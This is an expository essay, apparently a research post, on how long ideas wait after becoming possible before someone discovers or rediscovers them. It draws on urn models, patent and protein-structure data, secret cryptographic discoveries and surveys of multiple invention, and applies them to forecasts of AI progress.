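Other mathematical versions of the adjacent possible give a different rate. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) fits one of them to patents and other data. In that version novelties grow hyperbolically, which means the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. In the urn model, the number of novelties grows at most in proportion to the number of draws. The idea that each novelty opens the way to others is therefore compatible with invention slowing down or speeding up.

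### How long a colour stays undrawn

In the worked example, the number of undrawn colours rose from three to five, while the chance of drawing blue fell from 33 to 7 per cent. Blue became less likely because new colours were added, along with extra copies of colours that had already been drawn. Similarly, a larger frontier leaves fewer searchers, on average, for each idea on it.

We can estimate how long a colour stays undrawn. When ρ is larger than ν, copies eventually make up most of the urn, which then holds about ρt balls. An undrawn colour has only one ball, so its chance on each draw is about 1/(ρt). Of the colours that entered at draw s, the share still undrawn at draw t is then roughly

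(s/t)^(1/ρ).

With ρ = 2, about half the colours that enter at draw 100 are still undrawn at draw 400, and about a tenth at draw 10,000. If ν is larger than ρ, the exponent becomes 1/ν. With ν = 4 and ρ = 2, about half the colours that enter at draw 100 are still undrawn at draw 1,600, so any one idea is likely to go unfound for longer when the frontier grows faster.

In the urn, the rate of discovery for each idea keeps falling, whereas in the simple model of rival inventors it stays constant once an idea is ripe.

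Two replies favour short delays. The first is that the model counts draws, not years, so a field that is expanding very fast can make up for a growing frontier. If the total number of draws ever made grows by 5 per cent a year, it takes about 28 years to quadruple, but if it doubles every year, it takes two.

The other is that AI may not need one particular idea. With the worked example's settings, about 140 colours are still undrawn at draw 10,000, so roughly one draw in 140 produces a new colour. Only one in 20,000 produces blue, if blue is still undrawn. If any of a hundred ideas would remove the same obstacle, the expected delay is much shorter than if only one would.

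Researchers also don't choose problems at random. Tria and colleagues found that related novelties came in clusters on Wikipedia and Last.fm, and they built a second version of the urn to reproduce this. Colours related to the last one drawn keep their full weight, and all others get a smaller weight, η. Ideas close to current work then tend to come up sooner than ideas in neglected areas. *Social Physics* (2026) adds that innovation is "not only search", because institutions decide where attention and capital go.

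*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) provides better evidence on real problem-solving, from 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including AI, materials discovery and theoretical computer science. The times between new records were heavy-tailed: very long waits were much more common than a constant rate would produce. Most attempts fell in long periods without progress. New records also tended to cluster, which made them somewhat predictable in the short term but not in the long term. The study measured waits between records, not lags from the date an idea became ripe, but its results are a reason to distrust forecasts that assume a steady flow of ideas.

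### Two centuries of American patents

*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) used US patents from 1790 to 2010 to test the idea that new things are made by combining old ones. Patent examiners label each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new, and add a code when the existing ones don't fit. Youn and colleagues treat these codes, about 161,000 in all, as the building blocks of invention.

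The numbers of patents, codes and combinations of codes grew together until about 1870. After that, new codes appeared much more slowly, but new combinations kept pace with patents. For almost the whole period, about 60 per cent of new patents used a combination that no earlier patent had used. The share of patents with only one code fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12 per cent.

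This is good evidence that inventors can keep inventing for a long time without many new building blocks, although the slowdown partly reflects when examiners think a technology deserves its own code. It doesn't show that new combinations come promptly, because the steady rate is per patent, not per year, and a combination counts the same whether it was made one year or a century after its parts became available.

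The number of untried combinations is enormous. About 13 billion pairs can be formed from 161,000 codes, before counting larger groups. If inventors patented 100,000 new pairs a year, they would need about 130,000 years to get through them. Most pairs are surely worthless, and Youn and colleagues give the example of an espresso-making toothbrush, which nobody needs. But inventors still have to work out which pairs are worth trying.

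Inventors seem to search close to what they already know. Youn and colleagues calculate that a random search would almost never produce the same combination twice, but inventors routinely repeat combinations. By the end of the period, about half of the patents with several technology codes had all of them in one broad class of technology. A useful combination of distant technologies could easily go untried for years.

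In the urn model, a colour drawn early gains copies and so keeps being drawn, but Youn and colleagues found hardly any such advantage for older technologies in the patents. The waiting times calculated above depend on those copies, so they show how a lag could grow but don't estimate real lags.

### Ideas as prerequisites of other ideas

Step three of the argument for short delays assumes that compute and data are the last prerequisites to arrive.

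Johnson's account of oxygen shows that a discovery may need earlier ideas as well as equipment. Joseph Priestley and Carl Wilhelm Scheele isolated the gas independently between 1772 and 1774. They needed scales that could detect tiny changes in weight, which instrument makers had developed only a few decades earlier. They also needed the ideas that air was worth studying and that it consisted of distinct gases, neither of which was widely accepted until the second half of the century. If we looked only at the equipment, we might date ripeness too early and think that chemists had been slow.

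Compute and data correspond to the scales, so the date of ripeness is the latest of three dates:

T(ripe) = max[T(compute), T(data), T(earlier ideas)].

Suppose that idea B builds on idea A and needs an amount of compute that becomes affordable in 2030. Researchers could have found A in 2026 but don't find it until 2034, and they find B a year later. A historian would count B as a prompt invention, because it came only one year after A made it reachable. But a forecast of 2030 based on compute would still be five years too early. Evidence that most ideas come promptly doesn't rule this out, because one slow idea can delay all the ideas that depend on it.

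Some missing prerequisites are easier to supply. Johnson argues that YouTube would have failed in 1995, when a two-minute clip could take an hour to download. Its founders started work in 2005, three years after Adobe's Flash software began to support video, and built the site on Flash. He suggests that without it they would have had to spend millions of dollars developing their own video standard. A rich enough company could have paid for that work, because its engineers would have known what the software had to do. An AI laboratory can likewise pay for better chips or more data, but it can't commission idea A while nobody knows what A is.

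## How often researchers duplicate each other's discoveries

How long an idea goes undiscovered depends partly on how many other people would have found it if its first finder had not. The lists of multiples omit discoveries made by only one person or team, so a better guide is the share of a whole body of work, such as every patent or every protein structure, that two teams produced separately. Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, has gathered several counts of this kind. Most are about 3 per cent or less, but they cover different lengths of time, which greatly affects the rediscovery rate he calculates from them.

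### Counts from scientists and their papers

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in the spring of 1966 and published the results in *Competition in Science* (1974). According to Clancy, 63 per cent said that another scientist had beaten them to a discovery at least once, and 16 per cent said more than once. On their current project, 1.2 per cent said it had already happened. Clancy assumes that the respondents were halfway through their projects on average, so he doubles this to estimate a chance of about 2.5 per cent per project.

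If scientists had a 2.5 per cent chance of losing the race on each project, they would need about 40 projects to have a 63 per cent chance of losing at least one. That seems a lot for people who were mostly in mid-career. One likely reason is that scientists drop projects when a rival publishes first, and dropped projects no longer count as current, which would make the 1.2 per cent too low. The 63 per cent may also be too high, because the respondents decided for themselves what counted as the same discovery.

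*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses database records rather than memory to identify races in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank before publication, and the bank keeps it hidden until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein count two teams as racing if they deposit structures of the same protein, or a very similar one, before either can see the other's work.

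In one race, a team at Leiden collected its data on an enzyme in February 2012, seven months ahead of a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before the Leiden team did. The Irvine structure became public in June and the Leiden one in August. The Leiden scientists learned of their rivals while their own paper was under review.

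Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects. In the published paper, 2.9 per cent is the chance that a rival's structure came out after a team had deposited its own but before the team's release date. Clancy treats this figure as the share of proteins with more than one discoverer, but it leaves out every race in which the losers heard about the rival's structure before finishing their own. Hill and Stein also excluded near-ties and pairs of papers that a journal published together.

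Two other counts rely on words and citations. Painter and colleagues, whose work Clancy describes, looked for technical words that first appeared in evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and were used again in later years. Of 3,488 such words, 197 (5.6 per cent) entered the field through more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers shared an author, so Clancy guesses that the true figure is 2 or 3 per cent. Most of the words also came from other fields (geneticists already used "exome", for example), so they are only a rough guide to discoveries.

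Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, searched the medical database PubMed for pairs of papers that later authors often cite side by side in the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers, or fewer than four pairs per 10,000. As he explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, the method depends on how scientists share credit. It misses a pair if one team took nearly all the citations or the other gave up.

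Bikard's method also requires each paper to have at least five citations, and at least three papers with full text available to cite both. Clancy doesn't know how many papers meet these conditions. The rate of duplication would be about 0.4 per cent if one in ten does, and nearly 4 per cent if only one in a hundred does. Bikard's pairs are therefore useful for studying duplication, but not for measuring how common it is.

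### Counts from patents

Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first person to make an invention, even if someone else applied first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the Patent Office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had made it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from the period and gets a duplication rate of 0.02 per cent. That rate leaves out anyone who gave up on an invention after finding that somebody else had already claimed it.

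Rejected applications give a much higher figure. Cotropia and Schwartz studied 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Examiners cited about 14 per cent of them as grounds for rejecting an application filed between 2008 and 2017, because the invention was not new. Many of those applicants only had to narrow their claims, so Clancy estimates how many of the overlaps were more serious. In a different sample, examiners objected to 56 per cent of applications for lack of novelty at some stage, and 32 per cent never became patents. At most 57 per cent of the objections were therefore fatal, even if lack of novelty caused all those failures. Applying that share to the 14 per cent gives 8 per cent, or about 0.8 per cent a year.

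That is 40 times the interference figure, if an interference covers roughly a year, although both come from the same patent office. The result evidently depends heavily on what we count as a duplicate. Clancy puts little weight on the 8 per cent. It may be too low, because many inventors give up on an idea after a patent search, or too high, because some applicants had read the earlier patent and tried to adapt it.

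In a partial check, Lück and colleagues found that when the Patent Office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted them, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by only 5 to 15 per cent. Most of the overlap therefore can't be explained by inventors being unable to find the earlier application.

Even real duplicates may not be independent. In *The determinants of parallel invention*, Kang and Bekkers (2022) studied patents by engineers from rival firms who were setting mobile phone standards. Two patents were up to about five times as likely to be similar if their inventors had attended the same meetings in person, with the chance reaching as much as 2.3 per cent. Some of these engineers might not have had the idea without the discussion, so a count of duplicates can exaggerate how easily an isolated researcher would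 have found it.

### From duplication to rediscovery

Clancy wants to know whether someone else would have found relativity if Einstein had died in childhood, and how soon. He supposes that a project takes a year and that a rival has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of finishing it first. If the researcher drops the idea and other people's chance of finding it stays at r per year, the probability that nobody has found it after T years is

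(1 − r)^T.

If r is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the idea has a 54 to 67 per cent chance of remaining unfound for twenty years. If the project takes two years instead of one, the same risk of being beaten to the discovery is spread over twice the time, halving r and raising the chance that the idea remains unfound to 74 to 82 per cent.

Hill and Stein's figure of 2.9 per cent, by contrast, understates the yearly rate because it covers only the two to six months between deposit and release. The table shows the results of Clancy's formula under several of these assumptions.

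| Chance that someone duplicates the idea | Period it covers | Rate per year | Chance that nobody finds it in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, from rejected patent applications | 10 years | 0.8% | 85% |
| 2–3%, Clancy's slower case | 2 years | 1–1.5% | 74–82% |
| 2–3%, Clancy's main case | 1 year | 2–3% | 54–67% |
| 2.9%, protein structures | 6 months | 5.7% | 31% |
| 2.9%, protein structures | 2 months | 16% | 3% |

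The best data on duplication therefore don't support the conclusion that a dropped idea will probably stay unfound for twenty years, but they don't establish the low figures in the last two rows either. A new result or technique often prompts rival teams to start on the same protein at about the same time, so the chance of having a rival is probably higher in those few months than at other times.

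If people find a ripe idea at the same constant rate before and after its first discovery, a rediscovery rate of 2 to 3 per cent a year means an average wait of 33 to 50 years from ripeness to first discovery. The argument for short delays would therefore fail if the ideas that AI lacked were like average papers. Its supporters can reasonably reply that important ideas are found faster, and Clancy agrees. He suggests that the rate for an important idea might be 10 per cent a year, which leaves only a 12 per cent chance that it goes unfound for twenty years.

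The 10 per cent figure is illustrative rather than measured. At that rate, half of such ideas would take more than about six and a half years to find, which is slow by the standards of an AI forecast. The rate would have to be 50 per cent for an idea to have even odds of being found within a year of becoming ripe.

### The rate changes over time and between ideas

Clancy points out that the rate he treats as constant could rise or fall over time. An idea may become easier to find as people fill in the knowledge around it, or harder as researchers move on to other subjects.

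A branching process is a mathematical model in which each member of a generation leaves a random number of offspring. *Re-inventing Willis* dates its discovery to 1845 and lists later rediscoveries, starting with one by Galton and Watson in the 1870s. The list has no more until 1922, but then has five by 1944. An estimate of the rate of rediscovery made in 1920 would therefore have been much too low. This is an extreme case, since it comes from a collection of ideas that people kept rediscovering.

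A new tool can also raise the rate suddenly. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) studies AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures without new experiments. Biologists had often spent months or years on a single structure. In July 2021 they gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures, including many for proteins that probably had no team working on them.

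Sometimes an organisation tries to cover the neglected targets. According to SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, structural genomics groups try to determine the structures of a wide range of proteins and care less than university laboratories about being first. But they and AlphaFold's developers could work from known protein sequences, and nobody has a similar list of the ideas that AI still lacks.

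Differences in rediscovery rates between ideas affect the calculation even if each idea's rate stays constant. Suppose that a tenth of ideas attract many researchers and have a rediscovery rate of 20 per cent a year, while the rest have a rate of about 0.6 per cent. The average is 2.5 per cent, within Clancy's range. If every idea had that average rate, 60 per cent would not have been rediscovered after twenty years. With the two groups, the figure is 81 per cent overall but only about 1 per cent for the popular ideas. Using an average rate can therefore make rediscovery seem more likely than it is for most ideas and much less likely than it is for popular ones.

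### Importance before and after the fact

There is good evidence that important work attracts more rivals. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on structures contested in a race received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Hagstrom found that highly cited scientists were more likely to have lost a race. Cotropia and Schwartz found that examiners were more likely to cite a patent against later applicants if it was valuable by other measures, such as whether its owner kept paying renewal fees.

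*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) similarly reports many simultaneous discoveries among papers that won Nobel Prizes. In 34 of the 80 it examines, the scientists acknowledge that someone else made the discovery independently. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, also found a rate far above Clancy's average among major historic inventions.

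Citations and prizes come after the discovery, though, and a race may itself draw attention to a result. Explaining why rivals gather requires knowing how important the target looked before they started. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) estimated this for proteins, using only information that researchers had at the outset. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, this included the type of protein, the organism it came from and earlier papers on related structures. Proteins that looked more promising attracted more competition, and teams finished them faster but did lower-quality work. Clancy notes that the most popular group of similar proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

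The rate for the most promising projects may well be above Clancy's 10 per cent. Hill and Stein selected projects in which one of the racing teams published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the loser was beaten early. In this set, the chance of losing a race between deposit and release was 8.1 per cent over six months, equivalent to about 16 per cent a year. They chose the set partly by where the papers were published, so it doesn't quite measure how promising the projects looked beforehand.

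Scientists expect more competition than this. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine they had just finished a very promising project. On average, the biologists guessed there was a 27 per cent chance that a rival would publish first. They may have been too pessimistic, or may have counted looser kinds of overlap.

Clancy concludes that the most fragile ideas are those "important in retrospect but not in prospect". Few people work on such an idea, because its value becomes clear only after someone has developed it. If one of them gives up, the next attempt may be decades away. Ideas that are obviously worth having are much safer, since several teams are usually trying to reach them.

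### Which group AI ideas belong to

The case for a high rate of duplication in AI is that companies expect more capable systems to be worth a great deal of money. A rich laboratory that runs into an obstacle has a strong reason to look for a way past it, and so do its rivals, so the obstacle should attract far more researchers than an average scientific question does.

However, researchers can share a goal without knowing which idea will achieve it. A structural biologist knows which protein to study, what a solution looks like and which method will probably work, since X-ray crystallography accounts for 91 per cent of solved structures. AI researchers may agree that they want a system that learns from less data, for example, without knowing which of many unproven approaches to pursue. Competition to reach the goal then mostly speeds up work on the approaches that already look promising.

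The average wait for the idea that makes an approach work is 1/(np), where n is the number of researchers working on the approach and p is each one's chance of finding the idea in a given year. If p is 1 per cent, the average wait is about five weeks for a popular approach with 1,000 researchers and ten years for an odd one with ten. If the field grows tenfold and every newcomer joins the popular approach, the average wait for the odd one is still ten years.

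A small but convincing result can make an odd approach popular. The long wait comes before that result, while the idea depends on a few people who believe in it and can pay to test it.

If cheaper compute allowed a hundred researchers to try the unusual approach instead of ten, the average wait would fall from ten years to one. The wait would stay at ten years if they used the extra compute only for larger versions of what already worked.

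## Discoveries made in secret or in isolation and found again

Researchers usually stop looking for a discovery once a rival publishes it, so Clancy had to calculate his rediscovery rates from the short period before publication. If a discovery stays secret, other people keep searching, and we can see how long one of them takes to find it.

A secret discovery also gives some of the information missing from the lists of multiples. If somebody made it in 1970, its prerequisites existed by then, at least for that person. If outsiders had them too, the public lag is at least as long as the gap between the secret discovery and the public one.

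### Public-key cryptography

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, usually a long number. In conventional cryptography, the sender and receiver must share a secret key before they can communicate. This is a serious burden on a large network. Whitfield Diffie points out in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (1988) that a network of 1,000 people contains about half a million pairs, each of which may need its own key.

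Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a secret beforehand. Simon Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* compares it to a padlock. Bob leaves open padlocks at post offices and keeps the only key, so Alice, or anyone else, can use one to lock a message in a box that only he can open. The mathematical version of the padlock is a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse without extra information. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering them from the product is extremely slow.

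James Ellis worked for the part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that provided codes for the government and armed forces. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that everyone in the 1960s thought secure communication obviously required a shared secret, so nobody had a reason to look for an alternative. He changed his mind after reading a Bell Telephone report from October 1944. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and subtract it at their end, so that an eavesdropper would hear only the noise. One night in bed, Ellis wondered whether ordinary encryption could do something similar. He proved within a few minutes that it could in principle, and he wrote up the proof in January 1970.

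He still had no practical method. Clifford Cocks supplied one, based on prime numbers, in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973). The receiver chooses two primes and sends their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. The receiver can reverse this easily because he knows the two primes.

Two months later, Malcolm Williamson (1974), in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, described another method, which required three transmissions. He then thought of a simpler one, in which two people agree on a key by exchanging powers of a number. Suppose both start with 2 and keep only remainders after dividing by 11. One secretly chooses 3 and sends 2³, which is 8. The other secretly chooses 4, calculates 2⁴, which is 16, and sends the remainder, 5. Each raises the number received to his own secret power, and both get a remainder of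 4, which is the key. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so that an eavesdropper can't feasibly work out the secret powers.

GCHQ kept all this secret until December 1997. Meanwhile, researchers in the United States made the same discoveries. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had the basic idea in 1974, and Diffie had it at Stanford in 1975. Diffie's colleague Martin Hellman discovered the exchange of powers in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then devised the RSA system, of which Cocks's method is a special case.

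| Discovery | In secret | In public | Gap between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Merkle, autumn 1974 | Nearly 5 years |
| The same | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie, May 1975 | 5 years 4 months |
| A practical system using prime numbers | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, spring 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key by exchanging powers | Williamson, between January 1974 and August 1976 | Hellman, May 1976 | At most 2 years 4 months |

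Each of these gaps runs until the public inventors had the idea. Diffie and Hellman presented their first paper in June 1976 and published the fuller *New Directions in Cryptography* in November.

The last row is the least certain. The earliest written account of Williamson's simpler method is his *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, dated 10 August 1976, three months after Hellman's discovery. Ellis says that Williamson thought of the method long before he wrote it down. Williamson explains that he delayed partly because he had come to "doubt the whole theory", having no proof that it was secure.

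Diffie and Hellman did not know about the work at GCHQ, according to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a profile on a US Defense Department website. *Going to war over prime numbers*, in Times Higher Education, reports that Diffie accepted the British claim to parallel invention. The MIT team was only partly independent of the other public inventors, because its members had read *New Directions*, which set out what such a system had to do. The paper reached them in autumn 1976, and they found a solution within several months. Most of the three and a half years between Cocks and RSA therefore passed before the MIT team had read the paper.

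The hard part for Merkle also seems to have been realising that the problem might have a solution. In an interview printed in *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels* (Merkle, 2002), he says he tried to prove secure communication impossible in these circumstances and couldn't. He worked out a method within days, although he had no particular background in cryptography. One person sends a million puzzles, each containing a key, and the other picks one at random and solves it. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle to solve. In Diffie's example, the two people need a few minutes to agree on a key, and an eavesdropper with similar computers needs about a year to find it.

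Merkle then struggled to interest anyone. His teacher advised him to work on data compression instead, and he dropped the course. In October 1975 a journal rejected his paper after a referee called it "not in the mainstream of present cryptography thinking". It appeared in 1978. Hellman recalls in *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (2002) that colleagues told him he was crazy to enter a field where the US National Security Agency (NSA) had spent huge sums for decades. If secrecy discouraged people from entering the field, the gaps in the table may be longer than they would have been in an open one.

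Diffie observes, however, that the systems that seemed both practical and secure in 1988 were all closely related. With so few good solutions available, people working on the problem were likely to find the same ones. The two communities did differ where they had more options. Ellis says his colleagues had not anticipated Merkle and Hellman's system based on the knapsack problem, which asks which of a set of numbers add up to a given total. That system proved weak, but according to Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the British also did not think of digital signatures, a valuable way to prove who sent an electronic message. Diffie had started from the problem of how to prove this.

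### Differential cryptanalysis

Differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking ciphers, took much longer to become public. IBM knew of it while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles each block of a message in sixteen rounds, each using bits of the secret key.

Don Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains how the method works. He had helped to design DES. An attacker who tries to follow one message through the rounds soon gets lost, because the key is unknown. Instead, the attacker has the machine encrypt two messages, a and b, that differ in a known way, and follows the difference between them. If k is the part of the key used in a round, then

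(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b,

where ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The key has cancelled out. DES next passes the bits through lookup tables, which turn some differences into certain others unusually often. In one example, a single output difference out of sixteen possible ones occurs in 8 of 32 pairs. By following the likeliest differences through many rounds and comparing them with the encrypted messages, the attacker can work out parts of the key.

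The IBM team knew about this "as early as 1974", according to Coppersmith, and chose the lookup tables to resist it. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret because disclosing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, began investigating differential cryptanalysis in 1988. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) describes how they broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. IBM had known of the technique about fourteen years before they began studying it, and about sixteen years before they published.

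Others were close behind or slightly ahead. Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas in 1988 to attack FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on a later version. A list of simultaneous discoveries would show several within about two years, although IBM had already made the discovery by 1974, which shows that a good team could make it by then.

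This delay is harder to explain by a lack of interest, because DES was the most widely used civilian cipher and many people had tried to break it. But its design probably made the technique harder to notice. An attack on all sixteen rounds needed more than 10^14 messages chosen by the attacker, so someone who experimented with differences on the full cipher would have had little success to encourage them. The delay is also about eleven years rather than fourteen if we count from the adoption of DES in 1977.

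### Scientists cut off from each other

War and political isolation have sometimes hidden a large part of science from one group of researchers. These cases are useful because each side's work is now public, whether or not the other side repeated it.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied how the First World War divided Allied scientists from those in Germany and the other Central Powers. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. Using papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930, Iaria and colleagues found that the share of citations to recent work from the other side fell by about 85 per cent relative to citations of work from home. Citations to the other side's prewar papers showed no similar fall, which suggests that scientists were unaware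 of the new work rather than unwilling to cite it.

The two sides had largely the same published science to build on in 1914, but the similarity between the titles of their papers then fell by half a standard deviation relative to papers from the same country. This suggests that shared knowledge wasn't enough to determine what they discovered next. However, titles show what scientists were working on, and the war gave each side new things to work on. Two sets of papers can also become less similar on average while still containing some of the same discoveries.

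The fall in output is stronger evidence that scientists could not easily replace what they were missing. American biochemists, who had relied on leading research from the other side, saw their yearly output of papers fall by about 30 per cent relative to that of American biologists, who had relied on research from home. Scientists who depended on enemy research also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations. Iaria and colleagues checked that deaths among scientists and work on chemical weapons did not explain the decline.

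Soviet mathematics was isolated for much longer. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran describe how the Soviet government controlled letters, travel and publication abroad to varying degrees between 1922 and 1992. From 1936, Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Soviet journals and in Russian.

American and Soviet mathematicians came to specialise in different subjects. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but in the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, and only 0.06 in statistics. Some of this difference had little to do with ideas, because Soviet researchers had less money for computers and could get into political trouble by studying sensitive data.

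Borjas and Doran also give much of the credit to particular people. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow from the 1930s, and his student Vladimir Arnold founded the field of symplectic topology. Americans did far less in these areas than the size of their profession would suggest. In the 1950s, John Milnor and Raoul Bott developed ideas about manifolds, which are curved spaces of any number of dimensions, and their students produced a body of work that Soviet mathematicians never matched. Borjas and Doran attribute this to the Soviet Union's lack of a similar "chance originator".

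When contact resumed around 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet visitor about a problem he had been unable to solve for twenty years. He had already asked everyone in America who might have known the answer. In the interview Clancy quotes, Diaconis says Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

Borjas and Doran, however, found no evidence that the arrival of Soviet mathematicians greatly increased the total output of mathematics. Clancy suggests this may be because the most important ideas had already crossed the border, or because mathematicians on both sides had found them independently.

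### Why some gaps were longer

Outsiders took two to five years to rediscover the parts of public-key cryptography, but some Soviet results remained unknown in America for decades. Demand probably explains much of the difference. As computer networks spread, anyone who thought about their security was likely to face the problem of sharing keys, but few Americans were working on the subjects that Kolmogorov's school had made popular in Moscow.

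Demand was not always enough, however. Cryptographers badly wanted to break DES, and Diaconis wanted his answer for twenty years, but each needed a method that hardly anyone around them was developing. In the earlier formula for the average wait, 1/(np), n is the number of people searching in the right place, which can be small even when many people want the result.

The gap for public-key cryptography is also only one observation. If outsiders find an idea at a constant rate, a gap of just over five years would not be surprising for any average wait between about two and fifty years. (At the bottom of that range, the chance of a gap this long or longer is about 10 per cent, and at the top, so is the chance of one this short or shorter.) The gap shows that a valuable idea can go five years before someone else discovers it, but one case isn't enough to establish what is typical.

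### Secrets that nobody found again

The known secret discoveries are a biased sample, because a discovery that nobody outside has repeated may still be secret. Ellis writes that agencies normally reveal their cryptographic secrets only when they clearly have nothing more to gain from keeping them. Often this is after someone else has published the same thing. Coppersmith described what IBM had known after Biham and Shamir had published, and GCHQ waited twenty years after RSA.

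Claims about such discoveries are hard to check. A director of the NSA said that his agency had found public-key cryptography about a decade before Diffie, but Diffie noted in 1988 that nobody had publicly offered evidence. If the claim is true, the NSA's lead over Diffie was about twice as long as Ellis's.

To see how large the bias could be, suppose outsiders rediscover secret ideas at a constant rate, and we hear only about those they rediscover within twenty years.

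| True average wait | Share of secrets we hear about | Average gap among those |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 98% | 4.6 years |
| 50 years | 33% | 9.3 years |
| 500 years | 4% | 9.9 years |

The average gap we would see is almost the same whether the true wait is 50 years or 500. Short gaps among declassified discoveries are therefore weak evidence that outsiders soon find most secrets. A count of unpublished methods that AI laboratories have found again would have the same bias if the laboratories disclosed only the methods that rivals had already found.

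Soviet mathematics could provide a better estimate, because its papers survive whether or not an American repeated the work. Clancy proposes taking the hundred most cited Soviet papers that had not reached the West and counting how many had an American counterpart. Comparing the dates of each pair would show how long Americans took to find important ideas again, and the count would show how often they never did.

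## How long historic inventions waited after they became possible

A count of Soviet papers would be useful because nobody chose the papers for reporting results that were discovered twice. Brian Potter has made a similar count for inventions by starting with a list of important ones and looking for rivals to each. In a later study, he tried to measure the time between an invention becoming possible and someone making it.

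### Rivals to the best-known inventions

*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) uses Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which is limited to those with a profound and lasting effect on the world. Potter kept the roughly 190 dated between 1800 and 1970, because earlier records have more gaps and historians have had less time to study later work. He looked for other people who had pursued each invention and sorted their efforts into three categories.

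| Category | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Someone described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked | Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent in 1926 for something like the transistor, which Bell Labs built two decades later |
| Serious effort | Someone tried to make the invention on a sound principle, even if they failed | Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia using high pressure and metal catalysts before Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded |
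| Success or near-success | Someone else's version worked or came close | Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both made light bulbs |

Potter found some kind of rival effort for 105 of the 190 inventions (55 per cent). In 72 of the 190 (38 per cent), a rival succeeded or nearly did. He found no rival for the 85 inventions outside the 105, though Merton would have suspected that many of them had rivals who gave up.

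Potter left out efforts that merely copied someone else's. Thomas Hancock doesn't count as a rival inventor of vulcanised rubber, for example, because he apparently started work after obtaining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. But Potter did not exclude people just because they might have known of other attempts, and he generally trusted historians who called two efforts independent. He admits that some of his decisions are probably wrong. Werner von Siemens had access to a publication about Fyodor Pirotsky's electric tram, for instance, and nobody seems to know whether he used it.

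The share of inventions with rivals did not change much between 1800 and 1970, although rival successes may have become rarer in the twentieth century. The share was also similar across electrical, chemical, mechanical, electronic and medical inventions.

These shares are far above the 2 to 3 per cent that Clancy found typical of scientific projects. Potter suspects this is partly because his list contains only the most important inventions, which solve problems that attract many people. Rusting steel, for example, was so costly that seven men in four countries independently discovered stainless steel. People also get similar ideas when something new becomes possible. Once they understood electricity, many thought of using it to send signals or make light.

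Another reason is that Potter allowed rivals much more time. Clancy's main case covers a year, but Lilienfeld was 22 years ahead of the Bell Labs patent, and Francisco Salvá proposed an electric telegraph in 1804, 28 years before Samuel Morse began work on his. If rivals had twenty years on average, a 38 per cent chance that one would succeed is equivalent to about 2.4 per cent a year, well within Clancy's range. If they had five years, the rate is about 9 per cent a year. Potter's survey is therefore good evidence that important inventions usually have rivals, but weaker evidence that the rivals arrive quickly.

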